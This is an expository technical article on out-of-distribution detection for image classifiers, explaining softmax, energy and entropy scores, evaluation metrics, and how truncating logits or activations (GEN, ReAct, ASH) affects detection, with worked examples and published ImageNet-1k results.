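# Truncating logits and activations before scoring in out-of-distribution detection

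## From a classifier's outputs to an out-of-distribution score

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the picture shows something not on the list. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that confidently labels a photograph of a crab as "clapping", although its training data contain nothing related to crabs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging such inputs, which belong to none of the classes in the training data. Inputs that do belong to one of those classes are called in-distribution (ID). A detector turns the classifier's internal numbers into a single score for each input and rejects inputs with a low score. Several detectors first discard or limit some of those numbers, which researchers call truncation.

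What happens after a rejection depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions asking a person, moving the system to a safe state, or giving no prediction. It counts an image as OOD only if no object from any ID class appears in it, even in the background. A change in image quality does not make an image OOD, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines one distribution as OOD relative to another if some region of the data space holds nearly all of the first distribution's probability and practically none of the second's.

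The detector compares a score S(x), which is higher for inputs that look ID, with a threshold λ. It accepts x if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise. As Sun, Guo and Li (2021) describe in *ReAct*, λ is usually set so that a large share of ID data, typically 95%, passes. This requires no OOD examples, so the detector's quality depends on the score.

Truncation methods are post-hoc, meaning that they are added to a classifier after training and leave its parameters unchanged. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) applies the term to any method that needs no further training. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) uses it more narrowly, for methods that also need no access to the training data. Some truncation methods are post-hoc only in the wider sense, because they use training images to set a threshold.

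### From image to probabilities

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that appears in many of the experiments on this subject. Its usual training set is ImageNet-1k, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. An image passes through the network's layers and reaches the penultimate layer as a feature vector z. In ResNet-50 this vector has D = 2,048 entries, called activations. A final linear layer converts them into one number per class:

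f(z) = Wz + b

The matrix W holds a row of weights for each class and b holds a constant for each class. The resulting numbers f₁, …, f_C are the logits, where C is the number of classes. The softmax function then makes them positive and scales them to sum to one, which gives the probability of class c as

p_c = exp(f_c) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C)).

In an invented example, an input produces six activations, z = (4, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.2), and the first class has weights (1, −2, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5) and constant 0.1. The logit for that class is 4 − 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 5. If the other four classes have logits of 3, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax probabilities are 0.860, 0.116, 0.016, 0.006 and 0.002.

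Both steps lose information, as Wang and colleagues point out. A linear map from 2,048 activations to 1,000 logits discards at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space, so two images with quite different features can have identical logits. The softmax step removes the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

### Four basic scores

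The table gives four common scores, with their values for the logits above and for the same logits lowered by 2. Logarithms are natural.

| Score | Formula | (5, 3, 1, 0, −1) | (3, 1, −1, −2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | max(p₁, …, p_C) | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Maximum logit | max(f₁, …, f_C) | 5 | 3 |
| Energy score | log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_C) | 5.151 | 3.151 |
| Negative Shannon entropy | p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C | −0.488 | −0.488 |

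The maximum softmax probability is the oldest of these baselines. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and warned against reading it as a level of confidence. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. Real digits tended to get even higher values, and a detector needs only that difference in ranking.

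The maximum logit score is the classifier's largest output before the softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) proposed it for classifiers with many similar classes, where an ordinary ID photograph can have a low top probability just because several closely related classes share the probability.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which takes in all the logits but gives most weight to the largest. The name comes from physics, where the energy carries a minus sign and is lower for familiar data. Detectors flip the sign so that ID inputs score higher. The same paper connects three of the scores through an identity:

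log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

In the example, 5 − 5.151 = −0.151, and exp(−0.151) = 0.860. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the difference between ID and OOD inputs that detection depends on. The paper illustrates this with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The top probabilities for one ID image and one OOD image, a street-view house number, were 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

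Negative Shannon entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its minimum, −log C, when all C classes are equally likely (−1.609 for five classes). Unlike MSP, it depends on how the probability outside the top class is spread over the other classes. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither score, which is why the last row of the table has the same value twice.

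### Percentiles, AUROC and FPR95

The p-th percentile of a set of numbers is the value below which p percent of them lie. The 90th percentile is also called the 0.9-quantile. The decision threshold λ that accepts 95% of ID inputs is the 5th percentile of the ID scores. Many truncation methods also use a percentile of the activations to decide what to cut.

Published comparisons mostly use two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A score that ranks inputs at random gets 50%, and a perfect score gets 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when λ is set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

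If five ID inputs score 10, 9, 7, 6 and 4, and five OOD inputs score 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1, the ID input has the higher score in 21 of the 25 ID–OOD pairs, so AUROC is 84%. Accepting at least 95% of the five ID inputs means accepting all of them, which puts λ at 4. Two of the five OOD inputs, those scoring 8 and 5, are also accepted, so FPR95 is 40%.

Lowering the weakest ID score from 4 to 1.5 reduces AUROC moderately, to 76%, but doubles FPR95 to 80%, because the threshold has to drop far enough to accept that input. FPR95 can also change much more than AUROC in real results. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on CIFAR-10, average AUROC over six OOD test sets rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, while FPR95 fell from 51.04% to 33.01%.

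In a second version of FPR95, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class and measure the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the first toy example, the detector would have to reject every input with a score up to 8, including three of the five ID inputs, so FPR95 would be 60% instead of 40%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers in the field cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive. The papers that introduced capping, pruning and truncated entropy use the first version of FPR95, which treats ID as positive.

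### The ImageNet-1k test sets

Most large-scale experiments use the ImageNet-1k validation images as ID data and take the OOD images from elsewhere. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) assembled the first four sets in this list.

- iNaturalist is a sample of 10,000 photographs from 110 plant classes that ImageNet-1k lacks.
- SUN contains 10,000 images from 50 nature-related scene categories, such as forest and iceberg.
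- Places contains 10,000 images from 50 categories of another scene collection.
- Textures consists of 5,640 images of patterns, such as stripes.
- OpenImage-O has 17,632 varied images that Wang and colleagues selected one by one from a general photo collection.
- ImageNet-O consists of 2,000 images from other ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because a ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to an ImageNet-1k class.
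- NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each one for ImageNet-1k objects.

Zhang and colleagues classify NINCO and the larger SSB-hard as "near-OOD", and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as "far-OOD". For ImageNet, this grouping reflects how well existing detectors perform on each set, because with 1,000 varied classes it is hard to judge by meaning alone which images are close to the classes.

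Some of these sets are contaminated with in-distribution images. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the older sets. Excluding unclear cases, they found ImageNet-1k objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 20.2% of ImageNet-O, but in only 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of iNaturalist. When a detector correctly accepts one of these images, it is counted as a false positive. Removing them cut the measured FPR by more than half in some cases and changed the gaps between detectors. A difference of a few points on Places is therefore weak evidence, while results on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are more trustworthy.

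The choice of classifier often matters more than the choice among the basic scores. Liu, Lochman and Zach measured average AUROC over four test sets. With BiT, a convolutional network, it was 77.0% for MSP, 78.4% for the maximum logit and 77.4% for energy. With Swin, a transformer, it was 87.6%, 88.4% and 87.8%, respectively.

Out-of-distribution detection remains unsolved. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from the ImageNet-1k validation set that, on re-examination, showed something outside the 1,000 classes. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors, several of them truncation methods, on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The best combination of detector and classifier still had an FPR95 of 64.4%.

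### Three operations under one name

"Truncation" can refer to three operations. Liu, Lochman and Zach use it for computing a score from only the largest probabilities (top-M truncation). Sun and colleagues use it for capping large activations, which other papers also call clipping or rectification. The third operation removes small activations and is more often called pruning. Top-M truncation and pruning keep the largest values and discard small ones, while capping reduces the largest values and keeps the small ones.

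| Operation | Acts on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-M truncation, M = 2 | Logits | (5, 3, 1, 0, −1) | (5, 3) |
| Pruning below the 50th percentile | Activations | (4, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.2) | (4, 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| Capping at 2 | Activations | (4, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.2) | (2, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.2) |

Top-M truncation happens after the linear layer. It leaves out of the score the terms for the many classes with the smallest logits or probabilities, because random variation across this long tail can add noise. In the example, the energy score changes from 5.151 to 5.127. The tail logits are removed rather than set to zero, because a zero logit would still add exp(0) = 1 to the sum. Negative entropy changes more than energy, from −0.488 to −0.380 if the two remaining probabilities keep their original values, because the three omitted classes hold 2.4% of the probability but contribute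 22% of the entropy. The predicted class stays the same because truncation always keeps the largest logit.

Pruning sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Because this happens before the linear layer, a zero removes the activation's contribution to every logit. With the threshold at the 50th percentile of the six activations, which is 0.35, 0.1 and 0.2 become zero and the existing zero stays. The first class's logit changes only from 5 to 5.1. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built their method ASH on this step because they held that late-layer features contain far more than the task requires.

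Capping replaces each activation a with min(a, c), where c is the cap. With c = 2, only one entry changes, from 4 to 2, and the first logit drops from 5 to 3. Sun and colleagues, who observed that OOD images often produce a few unusually large activations, use capping in their method, ReAct. Capping and pruning both alter the logits, so either can change the predicted class. A system can avoid that by using the altered activations only for the score and classifying accepted images from the original ones.

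The source of the threshold also affects how much a method changes each image's activations. ReAct caps activations at a training-set threshold, a fixed percentile of activations pooled over ID data, so an image whose activations are all below the cap is unchanged. ASH uses a per-input threshold, a percentile of the image's own activations, so it removes roughly the same share of entries from every image, however large or small the activations are.

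A detector can use more than one of these operations because they act at different points in the network. Liu, Lochman and Zach tested a version of their method that caps the activations, recomputes the logits and probabilities, and then scores only the top classes. Djurisic and colleagues combined ASH with ReAct, applying both to the activations.

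## How many small logits can distort a score

A classifier with 1,000 classes gives each image 1,000 logits, most of them for classes unrelated to the image. A single small logit has almost no effect on a score, but hundreds together can distort it. Their combined effect depends on the score, the number of classes and the size of the largest logit.

### The tail's share of the energy score

With the logits in descending order, so that f₁ is the largest, the energy score splits into two parts:

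energy = f₁ + log(1 + exp(f₂ − f₁) + … + exp(f_C − f₁))

The first part is the maximum logit. The second part, the tail term, is close to zero when the top class is far ahead. When all logits are equal, it reaches its maximum of log C, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes and 2.3 for ten.

The logits in this example are assumed, not measured. Suppose 999 of a classifier's 1,000 logits follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the largest logit is 6. The exponential of each small logit averages exp(0.5) = 1.65, so the 999 exponentials add up to about 1,647. The largest logit adds exp(6) = 403. The small logits together therefore contribute about four times as much as the largest one, and the energy score is log(2,050) = 7.63. The table shows the effect of raising every small logit by 0.5.

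| Classes | Top logit | Energy | Energy with the tail raised by 0.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 7.63 | 8.05 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 12.01 | 12.02 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 6 | 6.04 | 6.06 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the top logit would have to rise from 6 to about 7.3 to have the same effect. Raising it by 0.5 adds only 0.12 to the score.

A small change in one logit changes the energy score by that amount times the class's softmax probability. A small shift in all the small logits therefore changes the score by the shift times their total probability, which is 80% in the first row, 1% in the second and 4% in the third. If the small logits are normally distributed, together they contribute more to the score than the top logit f₁ when f₁ is below log(C − 1) plus their mean plus half their variance. In the example, this limit is 7.4 for 1,000 classes and 2.7 for ten.

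Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that the largest logits dominate the softmax, especially for confident predictions. In the calculation, this holds for a top logit of 12 but not for a top logit of 6, and a detector has to rank inputs of both kinds.

Real energy scores reach the range where the tail matters. In plots by Liu, Lochman and Zach, the scores of the Swin transformer on ImageNet-1k and four OOD sets lie roughly between 7 and 12. Xia and colleagues found that the logits of each input averaged close to zero in the networks they trained. If the same holds for Swin, its energy score cannot fall below log 1,000 = 6.9. The 999 classes below the top one would hold at least 90% of the probability at a score of 7, and at least a third at a score of 8. At 12, they could hold less than 1%.

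### Generalized entropy and very small probabilities

Entropy scores can be far more sensitive to the tail. Liu, Lochman and Zach replace the Shannon term −p log p with p^γ(1 − p)^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1, and use the negative sum over classes as the score. They set γ to 0.1 so that the measure would react to slight departures from a prediction that puts all its probability on one class.

Each class contributes at most about 0.87 to this sum, which happens at p = 0.5. A class with a probability of one in a million still contributes 0.25. For example, with 1,000 classes, 900 such classes contribute about 226 although they hold only 0.09% of the probability, while the other 100 contribute at most 63 in total. Doubling the 900 tiny probabilities raises their contribution by about 16, to 242. In Shannon entropy, the same doubling raises their contribution from 0.012 to 0.024.

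Since p_j = exp(f_j − energy), the factor p_j^0.1 equals exp((f_j − energy)/10), so the exponent 0.1 divides all differences between logits by ten. A logit 14 below the energy score has a weight of about one millionth in the softmax but about a quarter in the generalized entropy.

Temperature scaling divides logits by a constant before taking exponentials. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score, tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher ones made ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart. As the temperature grows, the energy score approaches a constant plus the mean of all logits, so the top class counts no more than any other. If that mean is near zero for every input, the score contains almost no information.

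Training also has little control over very small probabilities. Liu and colleagues derive the gradient of the usual training loss, which pushes each wrong class down in proportion to its current probability. A class with a probability of one in a million gets almost no push, so training hardly affects whether it ends up at one or two in a million. That doubling changes the class's generalized-entropy term by 7%.

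Liu, Lochman and Zach warn that small random changes in the tail can alter how generalized entropy ranks inputs, and that the problem grows with the number of classes. They propose top-M truncation, which made the score robust in their synthetic tests.

### When the tail is noise

Liu, Lochman and Zach suggest that the lowest logits introduce "noise". Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) also call the tail noise in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, because its values overlap heavily between ID and OOD inputs. Overlap alone does little harm, since a quantity that is the same for every input cannot change their order. The tail does harm when it varies between inputs for reasons unrelated to whether they are OOD.

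This variation builds up faster when the tail terms move together. The sum of n terms, each with standard deviation s, has standard deviation s√n if the terms vary independently and ns if they all rise and fall together. In the first energy example, drawing all 999 small logits independently for each input would give the energy score a standard deviation of about 0.03, whereas shifting them all by 0.5 moved the score by 0.42.

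Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this averaging in *Top-nσ* for language models, which choose the next token from a vocabulary much as a classifier chooses a class. If the logits are independent draws from one distribution, the sum of their exponentials approaches the number of logits times the average exponential. In a classifier, a tail of small logits like this would add nearly the same amount inside the logarithm for every input. The energy score would then rank inputs almost exactly as the maximum logit does, and removing the tail would help very little.

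Real logits are not independent, because the classifier computes all of them from the same feature vector. Even a weak positive correlation can greatly increase the standard deviation of a sum with many terms. If each of n terms has standard deviation s and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the sum is s√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). With 999 terms and ρ = 0.01, this is 3.3 times the standard deviation for independent terms.

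A rise of 0.5 across the whole tail, as in the first example, may be uncommon in practice. Xia and colleagues found near-zero means, and Liang and colleagues report that the mean logits of ID and OOD inputs are often similar. One reason is that the gradient of the usual training loss sums to zero over the classes, so training does not push all the logits up or down together. But the tail can also contribute more to the energy score when its logits spread out. If the small logits are normally distributed, their average exponential is exp(mean + variance/2), so increasing their standard deviation from 1 to 1.41 has the same effect on the score as raising each of them by 0.5. Multiplying the feature vector by a constant greater than 1 would spread out all the logits in this way, except that the bias terms in b would stay fixed.

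Some of the distortion comes from fixed differences between classes. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get larger logits on ID data even when the evidence for them is no stronger. An offset of 1 in a class's logit multiplies its term in the energy sum by about 2.7. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy score, which corrects the terms without discarding any.

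Whether the tail belongs in a score depends on how much it adds to the separation between ID and OOD inputs compared with how much it adds to the spread. Suppose the top logit is on average Δ higher for ID inputs and has standard deviation σ in both groups. The tail contributes a further difference δ and has standard deviation τ, independent of the top logit. Including the tail changes the separation, measured in standard deviations, from

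Δ/σ to (Δ + δ)/√(σ² + τ²).

If the scores follow normal distributions, AUROC depends only on this ratio, so keeping the tail improves AUROC only if the second value is larger. The table uses an invented example with Δ = 3, σ = 2 and 900 tail terms, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. In two of the rows, each tail term is also 0.001 higher on average for ID inputs.

| Tail included in the score | Difference in means | Standard deviation | AUROC |
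|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 | 86% |
| Independent terms, higher for ID | 3.9 | 2.1 | 91% |
| Independent terms, same for ID and OOD | 3.0 | 2.1 | 85% |
| Terms that move together, higher for ID | 3.9 | 18.1 | 56% |

The second and fourth rows use the same individual terms. The tail helps when these terms vary independently, because their small differences add up faster than their random variation, but when the terms vary together, the variation hides those differences. An uninformative tail of independent terms lowers detection performance by only about one point.

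Even very low logits can be informative in real classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) sorted each image's logits and tested every rank as a separate score on eight ImageNet-1k models. In Eva, a large vision transformer, the 190th and 900th largest logits separated ImageNet-1k from iNaturalist as well as the maximum logit did, but the two datasets' values overlapped heavily at the 2nd and 350th. In ResNet-50d, a variant of ResNet-50, the 190th, 350th and 900th worked as well as the maximum. Each of the eight models had at least one lower rank that matched or beat the top logit, but the useful ranks differed between models. In Swin, for example, ranks around the 200th did very poorly.

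A difference in spread could explain part of this pattern. If both groups have logits centred on zero but ID logits are more spread out, they will be higher at the top ranks and lower at the bottom ones. At some rank in between, the two groups will have the same values, so the logit there won't help separate them. If both distributions were symmetric, this would happen near the 500th rank, so the overlap at the 350th in Eva suggests that their shapes differ as well.

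### Why the tail can help one score and hurt another

Since log MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score, it equals the negative of the tail term. A larger tail term therefore raises the energy score and lowers log MSP by the same amount. The maximum logit does not depend on the tail.

OOD inputs often have higher logits outside the top class than ID inputs do. Liang and colleagues observed this in two sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions of the classes. ID images had a higher top logit and a lower average logit over the other classes than OOD images had. Many moderately high logits can together give an OOD image a misleadingly high energy score.

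The table shows this for 1,000 classes, with the same assumed distribution as before. The ID input has a top logit of 8, and the OOD input has a top logit of 6 and a progressively higher tail.

| Input | Top logit | Mean of the other logits | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 8 | 0 | 8.44 | 0.644 |
| OOD | 6 | 0 | 7.63 | 0.197 |
| OOD | 6 | 0.5 | 8.05 | 0.129 |
| OOD | 6 | 1 | 8.49 | 0.083 |

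In the last row, the OOD input has a higher energy score than the ID input even though its top logit is lower by 2. The same change in the tail makes the two inputs easier to separate by MSP. Removing the tail would help the energy score here but would remove information that is useful to MSP.

Results on real classifiers differ in the same way. Liu, Lochman and Zach measured the average AUROC of the three scores on OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, using convolutional networks (RepVGG and ResNet-50-D) and transformers (ViT and DeiT).

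| Classifier | MSP (tail subtracted) | Maximum logit (tail ignored) | Energy (tail added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 89.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 75.5% | 71.3% |

The maximum logit and energy columns differ only by the tail term. Adding it made results about four points worse for DeiT and ResNet-50-D and 0.3 points better for ViT. If we include BiT and Swin, which the same paper tested, the energy score was worse than the maximum logit for five of six classifiers.

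Shijo and colleagues also found that the best of the three scores depended on the network, as measured by FPR95 averaged over six OOD sets. For ResNet-50d, MSP was best at 77.8%, followed by the maximum logit at 80.3% and energy at 86.1%. The order was reversed for MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, with energy at 64.3%, the maximum logit at 66.4% and MSP at 75.0%. For Swin, the maximum logit was best.

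Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 ImageNet-1k classifiers on OOD classes sorted by how hard they are to detect. They found that detection methods help more on some inputs than others, and can make detection worse for some models and levels of difficulty.

Architecture alone does not determine which score works best. ViT and DeiT are both transformers with about 86 million parameters, but switching from MSP to energy raised AUROC by 5.6 points for ViT and lowered it by 6.6 for DeiT.

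One possible cause is label smoothing, a training technique that takes a small share α of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all classes. Xia and colleagues show that it adds a downward push on the top logit of

α(1 − P_error) − α/C,

where P_error is the probability that the prediction is wrong. The push is strongest when the prediction is likely to be right. In a ResNet-50 that they trained this way, wrong predictions had higher top logits than correct ones with the same MSP. If OOD inputs behave like wrong predictions, the maximum logit and energy scores will rank them too high.

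The published training recipes for ResNet-50-D and DeiT both use label smoothing, which is consistent with these models' results. But Swin's recipe uses it too, and for Swin the energy score was slightly better than MSP. In addition, Xia and colleagues studied the rejection of misclassified images, not OOD detection. The link to label smoothing therefore remains a hypothesis.

The best sign can even differ between ranks within one model. Shijo and colleagues standardized the logit at each rank by its mean and standard deviation on training images, then combined the top logit with the average of the other 999. When all 999 had the same sign, subtracting the average worked better for ResNet-50d and adding it worked better for MobileNetV3. They then chose a sign for each rank by comparing training images with artificial OOD examples, made by blending pairs of training images and by sampling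 unlikely feature vectors. A rank got a plus if its average logit was higher for the training images and a minus otherwise. This improved the score for every model, which suggests that some of the apparent noise in a fixed formula is useful information with the wrong sign.

### Truncating before or after the softmax

Leaving the small logits out of the energy score removes their influence completely, as long as they stay outside the top M. For scores based on softmax probabilities, if a detector computes the probabilities before keeping the M largest, the discarded classes still affect the ones it keeps, because the denominator of every probability sums over all classes.

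In the earlier example with logits (5, 3, 1, 0, −1), the two largest softmax probabilities were 0.860 and 0.116. If the three smallest logits rise by 1, these probabilities fall to 0.826 and 0.112, so even a score that uses only these two probabilities is affected. Cutting the list to (5, 3) before the softmax gives 0.881 and 0.119, and changes in the other three logits then make no difference as long as those logits stay below 3.

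The more classes there are, the more the small logits together add to the softmax denominator. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all logits stay within fixed bounds, every softmax probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. For example, a class whose logit is 6 above all the others has a probability of 98% among ten classes but only 29% among 1,000.

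The generalized entropy with γ = 0.1 shows how much of the tail's effect remains after truncation. In an invented example, an input has one logit of 6, 99 logits of 2 and 900 logits of 0, and the lowest 900 are raised to 0.5. The table gives the entropy sum for three ways of treating those 900 logits.

| Classes in the sum | Before the rise | After the rise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 477.37 | 486.49 | +9.12 |
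| Top 100, chosen after the softmax | 57.26 | 55.84 | −1.42 |
| Top 100, chosen before the softmax | 60.66 | 60.66 | 0 |

Truncating after the softmax makes the score respond much less to the discarded logits, but it also reverses the direction of the response. When the discarded logits rise, the softmax denominator grows and lowers all 100 remaining probabilities by 22%, which shrinks their entropy terms. The score is the negative of the sum of these terms, so it rises, and the input looks more like ID data. If the discarded logits are higher for OOD inputs, this effect makes those inputs harder to detect.

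Liu, Lochman and Zach truncate after the softmax. This suits a classifier that provides only probabilities, but the result of truncating before the softmax can still be recovered in that case, because dividing the M largest probabilities by their sum gives the same values as a softmax over the M largest logits. Truncating after the softmax leaves MSP unchanged because the largest probability is always kept, while truncating before it changes MSP because the top class is then compared with only M − 1 others.

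Tang and colleagues truncate logits before the softmax when generating text. They keep every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the largest and set the other logits to minus infinity, so that their exponentials are zero. Temperature does not affect which tokens remain, because it scales each logit's distance from the largest and the standard deviation by the same factor. Liang and colleagues also select from the raw logits, but their score, LogitGap, uses differences between logits and has no softmax denominator.

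## Scoring only the top classes: truncated entropy and truncated energy

Discarding small logits in OOD detection goes back to GEN (generalized entropy), a 2023 method that scores an image using only its most probable classes. Liu, Lochman and Zach designed it for classifiers that expose only their output probabilities, as many commercial ones do. They also tried the same truncation on the energy score.

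### How GEN computes a score

1. Apply the softmax function to all C logits.
2. Sort the resulting probabilities from largest to smallest.
3. Keep the M largest, without rescaling them.
4. Compute the generalized-entropy term p^γ(1 − p)^γ for each of them and add up the results.
5. Reverse the sign, so that ID inputs score higher.

As a formula:

GEN = −[p₁^γ(1 − p₁)^γ + … + p_M^γ(1 − p_M)^γ]

For ImageNet-1k, Liu, Lochman and Zach settled on γ = 0.1 and M = 100, a tenth of the classes.

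In the opening example, the logits (5, 3, 1, 0, −1) give top-two probabilities of 0.860 and 0.116. With γ = 0.1 and M = 2, the corresponding terms are 0.809 and 0.797, so the score is −1.606. Without truncation, it would be −3.403. The three least probable classes contribute 53% of the full sum, compared with 22% of the Shannon entropy.

The usual training losses are lowest when the classifier puts all the probability on one class, so images similar to the training data should get predictions close to that. Liu, Lochman and Zach combine this with the result that if an entropy is concave and treats all classes alike, its negative equals, up to a constant, a statistical distance between the prediction and a uniform one. A high score therefore means that the prediction is far from complete uncertainty. Shannon entropy also has this property, and γ selects one entropy from a family of alternatives.

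### Why a small γ needs truncation

When γ is very small, p^γ(1 − p)^γ is close to 1 + γ log(p(1 − p)), so each class's contribution depends on the order of magnitude of its probability. Shannon entropy multiplies each logarithm by the probability, so improbable classes contribute almost nothing. The two scores can therefore rank the same two inputs differently, as in this invented example with ten classes and no truncation.

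| Prediction | MSP | Negative Shannon entropy | Negative generalized entropy, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1, the other eight near 0.000001 | 0.90 | −0.325 | −3.58 |
| 0.95, the other nine sharing 0.05 equally | 0.95 | −0.308 | −6.09 |

The first prediction might come from an in-distribution photograph of a dog that could belong to either of two breeds, and the second from an unfamiliar object that slightly resembles many classes. The second looks more familiar under MSP and Shannon entropy, but the first looks much more familiar under the generalized entropy.

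With 1,000 classes, the same sensitivity lets random variation in the tail change how the inputs rank, so GEN keeps only M terms. Truncation also changes what the score measures, because only the full sum is linked to distance from a uniform prediction. The next table shows GEN scores with γ = 0.1 for three invented predictions over 1,000 classes.

| Prediction | M = 2 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
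| 99% on one class, the rest spread evenly | −0.95 | −31.9 | −316.6 |
| 99% spread evenly over 100 classes, 1% over the others | −1.26 | −63.0 | −350.6 |
| Uniform over all 1,000 classes | −1.00 | −50.1 | −501.1 |

Only the full sum ranks the three predictions in the expected order. With M = 100, the confident prediction's score is well separated from the other two, but the uniform prediction scores as more familiar than the one spread over 100 classes. With M = 2, the uniform prediction scores nearly the same as the confident one. So M has to be small enough to leave out the noisy tail but large enough for the score to reflect how widely the probability is spread. Rescaling the kept probabilities to sum to one would correct the misordering at M = 100 by giving the two uncertain predictions the same score.

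*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gen*, from the pytorch-ood library of OOD detectors, omits the truncation and sums the terms for all classes. It raises any probability below one in ten million to that value, at which a class still contributes 0.20 to the sum. This floor affects only classes whose logits are more than 16.1 below the energy score. On Swin, where energy scores are between about 7 and 12, most of the tail is probably above the floor. Results from this version on ImageNet-1k may therefore differ considerably from the published ones.

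### The 2023 results

Liu, Lochman and Zach tested GEN on publicly released versions of BiT, RepVGG, ResNet-50-D, DeiT, Swin and ViT, with ImageNet-1k accuracies between 80.5% and 85.4%. They used the same γ and M throughout and took the OOD images from OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O.

Averaged over all classifiers and OOD sets, GEN reached an AUROC of 85.74%, compared with 81.85% for the maximum logit, 81.55% for MSP and 80.08% for energy. Its average FPR95 was 54.53%, compared with 57.85% for the maximum logit, 61.51% for MSP and 61.05% for energy. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 for each classifier, averaged over the four OOD sets.

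| Classifier | MSP | Negative Shannon entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 76.97 / 78.69 | 78.61 / 80.94 | 80.00 / 81.00 |
| ResNet-50-D | 77.99 / 68.10 | 78.82 / 66.41 | 82.75 / 62.08 |
| RepVGG | 78.02 / 70.83 | 79.01 / 71.81 | 81.33 / 66.00 |
| DeiT | 79.44 / 66.22 | 80.61 / 61.78 | 84.61 / 59.68 |
| Swin | 87.58 / 43.36 | 89.60 / 34.40 | 91.46 / 32.28 |
| ViT | 89.33 / 41.89 | 91.91 / 30.41 | 94.31 / 26.14 |

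On the two cleanest test sets, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist, GEN's average AUROC was about three points higher than MSP's and its FPR95 was seven to eight points lower, so the gain does not depend on the contaminated test sets.

BiT is the exception for FPR95. GEN raised AUROC by three points over MSP, but it accepted more OOD images at the 95% threshold on each of the four sets. Liu, Lochman and Zach also tested a second set of BiT weights, and there GEN had a higher AUROC than MSP on all four sets but a worse FPR95 on three. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, so GEN probably gives some of BiT's ID images very low scores while ranking most of the others better. With BiT on ImageNet-O, all the basic scores accepted more than 96% of the OOD images at this threshold, which is worse than the 95% a random score would accept.

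Liu, Lochman and Zach report a lower AUROC on ViT for GEN (94.31%) than for energy (94.89%) or the maximum logit (94.56%), which contradicts their statement that GEN had the best AUROC on every architecture. Methods that also use training data did better overall. The score from *ViM*, which accounts for how far an image's features lie from the main directions of variation in the training features, averaged 90.45%.

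### Varying the number of classes in the score

To choose M, Liu, Lochman and Zach varied it up to 1,000 with γ fixed at 0.1. About 100 classes generally worked well, and including more made detection worse on most architectures, but not on ViT.

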